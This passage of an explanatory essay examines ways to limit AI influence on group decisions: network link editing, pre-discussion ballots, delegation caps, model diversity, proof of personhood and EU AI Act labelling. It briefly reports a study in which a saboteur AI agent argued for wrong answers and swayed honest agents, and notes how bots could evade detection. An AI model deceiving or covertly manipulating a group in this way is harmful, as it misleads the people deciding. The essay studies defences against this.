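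Two-way links are harder to edit because each one changes what two people see, but *Eliminating Majority Illusion is Easy* (Dippel, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) gives fast methods that remove the illusion for everyone with as few changes as possible. In one of the paper's examples, every member of a network with 12 links is misled. An editor who may only add links has to add 11, and one who may only remove links has to remove all 12. An editor who may do both can fix the network by adding three links and removing three.

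A less ambitious goal can be harder to compute. In *On the Complexity of Majority Illusion in Social Networks*, Grandi, Ramanujan and colleagues (2022) studied the problem of an editor who may leave some members misled, which is NP-hard. The editor has to choose whom to leave misled, and the number of possible choices grows very quickly. Dippel and colleagues also proved that the problem is usually NP-hard when the level of support everyone must see is something other than a simple majority. For instance, it is hard to ensure that everyone sees at least 60% support for the leading side, but easy to ensure 50%.

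The bigger practical obstacle is that the editor has to know everyone's opinion. Opinions change, and a network repaired for the vote on the lift may mislead people about the garden. People can also ignore a neighbour whom someone else added to their feed.

The evidence for link editing is stronger in AI teams, because AI agents are more obedient than people. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) tested a method that adjusts which agents influence each other as a debate develops. On school maths problems, it reduced the rate at which agents with the right answer gave in to a mistaken majority from 43.3% to 12.5%. Accuracy rose only from 93.5% to 94.0%, since the agents rarely got these problems wrong. On questions built around common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 80.8%. All of these tests used one small model.

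### Collecting judgments before discussion

The residents could each write down a preference before anyone opens the group chat. The agent then can't gain influence by speaking first, and the association has a record to compare with the final vote. If the first ballot is 7–2 for the roof and the second is 6–3 for the lift, at least four people changed their minds. This doesn't prove that the agent caused the change, but the residents can look for the cause in the discussion between the two ballots.

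A group could go further and count only the first ballot. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, debate among AI agents doesn't raise their expected belief in the correct answer, so on average debate is no better than independent voting. Some experiments support this. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents that checked their own work alone did better than agents that debated without guidance. Debate also took more computation. A mixed team of Qwen and Llama agents processed about 16,300 tokens (fragments of words) per maths problem when debating, compared with 5,400 when working separately.

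Discussion helps more with open-ended work. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), debate among five different models raised a quality score from 79.2 to 85.6 compared with independent voting, though it lowered a diversity score from 3.41 to 3.29. Discussion also matters when only the agent has read the surveyor's report, because if the group votes first, the other members vote without that information. Recording first judgments and then letting people revise them keeps most of the benefit and requires one extra ballot.

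### Capping and expiring delegated votes

A cap limits how many votes one delegate may cast. Arbitrum DAO effectively capped one delegate when it cut the AI-run pool from 7 million tokens to 100,000. According to L2BEAT, which proposed the cut, 100,000 would keep the pool among the meaningful delegates without letting it swing a vote. Members who commented under *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* mostly objected to the pool's change of purpose, because they had lent the votes to bring more people into governance. One pointed out that the DAO had never set targets for judging the experiment. Areta, another delegate, opposed cutting the pool to zero because of the DAO's quorum problem, but the option it voted for still removed nearly 99% of the pool's votes.

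*The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* points out that people can get around general caps on delegation. Anyone whose delegation the system refuses can look up how the delegate voted and copy the ballot. The delegate keeps the same influence, but the register no longer shows it. Copying an AI delegate is even easier because people can ask the same model how to vote.

The paper instead proposes letting people name two delegates they trust and having the system choose between them to keep the largest number of votes held by any one delegate small. In its model, where newcomers choose delegates at random from earlier members, this maximum grows as a power of the group's size when each person names one delegate, but far more slowly when they name two. Naming a third adds little benefit. Finding the best assignment is NP-hard, but there are workable approximations. However, if someone names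 two AI delegates that run on the same model, dividing votes between them does not reduce that model's influence.

Delegations could also expire unless people renew them, or be suspended whenever people vote directly. *Power in Liquid Democracy* (2026) calculates the effect when each delegation in a chain is active with probability p. A chain of any length then adds, on average, at most p/(1 − p) votes to the delegate at its end. That limit is one vote if people vote directly half the time, and nine if they do so a tenth of the time.

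This limits long chains like the one from Dev through Carla and Ben to the agent, but it does little about a delegate that many people choose directly. If a million people delegated directly to an AI, and each delegation was active half the time, the AI would still cast 500,000 votes on average.

### Using different models

A team or a group of voters can use different models so that one model's mistakes don't decide everything. The difficulty is knowing which models really differ. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten AI judges (five models, each with two styles of prompt) which of two answers was better. If n judges have an average correlation of r between their errors, they carry about as much evidence as this many independent judges:

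n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The ten judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the group was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company.

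Mixing strong and weak models increased independence more. Adding five small open models to six leading ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but didn't always improve decisions. On one set of questions, the majority of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second set, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

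*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found the same weakness in a system with separate roles. The errors of a Gemma model and a large Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that audits should measure how models fail together instead of counting companies or model families. An operator can do this with questions that have known answers, but no such questions exist for matters of preference.

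Including a different model in a team can also protect it against a saboteur. In a test by Nilayam and colleagues, two honest Llama agents debated with a third that argued for wrong answers. On problems that both honest agents first got right, at least one of them ended up wrong 31% of the time. Replacing one of the honest Llamas with a different honest model cut this to 6%. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of diversity, because the 6% figure includes the replacement model's own answers, and that model may simply have been better at maths.

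The outsider is also a risk, since it could be the saboteur. Honest agents' final accuracy was 42% in a team of three Llamas, 71% with an honest outsider and 22% with a misleading one. On those figures, adding an outsider raises accuracy on average only if the chance that it is misleading is below about 59%. Most operators can be confident that the chance is far lower for a model they chose themselves. Mixing models also did little to reduce conformity in *The Cost of Consensus*, where agents in mixed teams gave in to each other about as often as agents in uniform ones.

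### Checking that accounts belong to people

Proof of personhood is a credential showing that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account in the same system. It prevents an operator from gaining influence simply by creating more accounts, because running a thousand bots would require a thousand willing people.

The usual alternative is to detect bots from their behaviour, but this produces many mistakes. The method of Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues caught a little over 60% of bots while wrongly flagging about 5% of people. An established classifier caught no more than 20% of bots at a similar error rate. Their method looks for accounts that retweet a lot but nobody retweets, so bots could evade it by posting copied text and retweeting each other.

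Proof of personhood requires people to show an identity document or submit to a biometric scan by somebody they trust, and those who can't or won't are excluded. Whoever issues the credentials can decide who takes part. Verification also doesn't prevent a person from letting an AI write all their posts.

### Labelling AI participants

A label lets people decide how much weight to give an agent, but it is less clear how much they do so, since labelled bots kept their effect in two of the games described earlier. Labels are the only measure here that is now law across the European Union.

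Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that supply AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this to AI agents, which should disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. Fines for breaches can reach 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An amendment that came into force in July postponed many duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports, but not the disclosure duty.

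Nothing in the guidelines deals specifically with group decisions. Applied to the positions an AI can hold in one, they seem to give these results:

| AI in a group decision | Must members learn that it is AI? |
|---|---|
| Agent that answers members in a chat or meeting | Yes, unless this is obvious, as with an internal assistant for trained staff |
| Bot that converses on a social platform | Yes |
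| Agent that posts but can't receive replies | Probably not, because there is no exchange |
| Delegate that votes without contacting other members | Probably only the person who instructs it |
| Team of agents whose advice one member forwards | Only the member who uses it |
| System that ranks posts | No |

The agent in the residents' association, which posts in a chat where nobody else writes, may therefore fall outside the rule, and so may the page that Ana forwards to her neighbours. Article 50 also requires labels on some published AI-written text about matters of public interest. The Commission does not count text as published when it stays within a closed group or an organisation. Published text needs no label if a person has properly reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle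 what the article means.

The duty to name the person behind an agent could matter more than the duty to label it as AI. If a thousand accounts all named the same operator, people could recognize them as one participant, which AI labels alone would not let them do. The Commission suggests that digital identity wallets could make such statements verifiable. Covert operators will ignore the rule, so it mainly helps with agents whose makers want to comply with the law.

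### The power of whoever makes the changes

Whoever runs the poll, edits the links or sets the cap gains some of the power that the measure takes from the agent. Methods that remove a majority illusion could also create one. Dippel and colleagues cite research on controlling elections by adding and removing links, and *Controlling Delegations in Liquid Democracy* (2024) examines how outsiders can manipulate who delegates to whom. An editor of the network can act without people noticing, whereas an AI hub has to persuade them.

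Rules that limit influence can be public and apply to everyone, but this works better for some measures than for others. Any member can check rules such as "no delegate may cast more than 1% of the votes" and "everyone sees the full count", and nobody needs to know people's opinions to apply them. Removing majority illusions by editing links requires the editor to decide first who is misled and about what. A group that wants to limit its editor's discretion should therefore try polls and caps first.

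Even a public rule can favour one side. A cap hurts whichever side has the most popular delegate, and a full count helps whichever side is narrowly ahead. If the residents adopt the rule before they know what they will vote on, it is harder for anyone to choose a rule that favours their side.

Platforms are the hardest case because they constantly change what people see. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to explain the main criteria by which they rank posts. Users can learn roughly how the system works from this explanation, but it would not reveal a 1% change in the weight of certain contacts, which was enough to reverse a majority in the simulations by Chiyomaru and Takemoto. To find a change that small, outside auditors would need logs of what the platform showed to whom.
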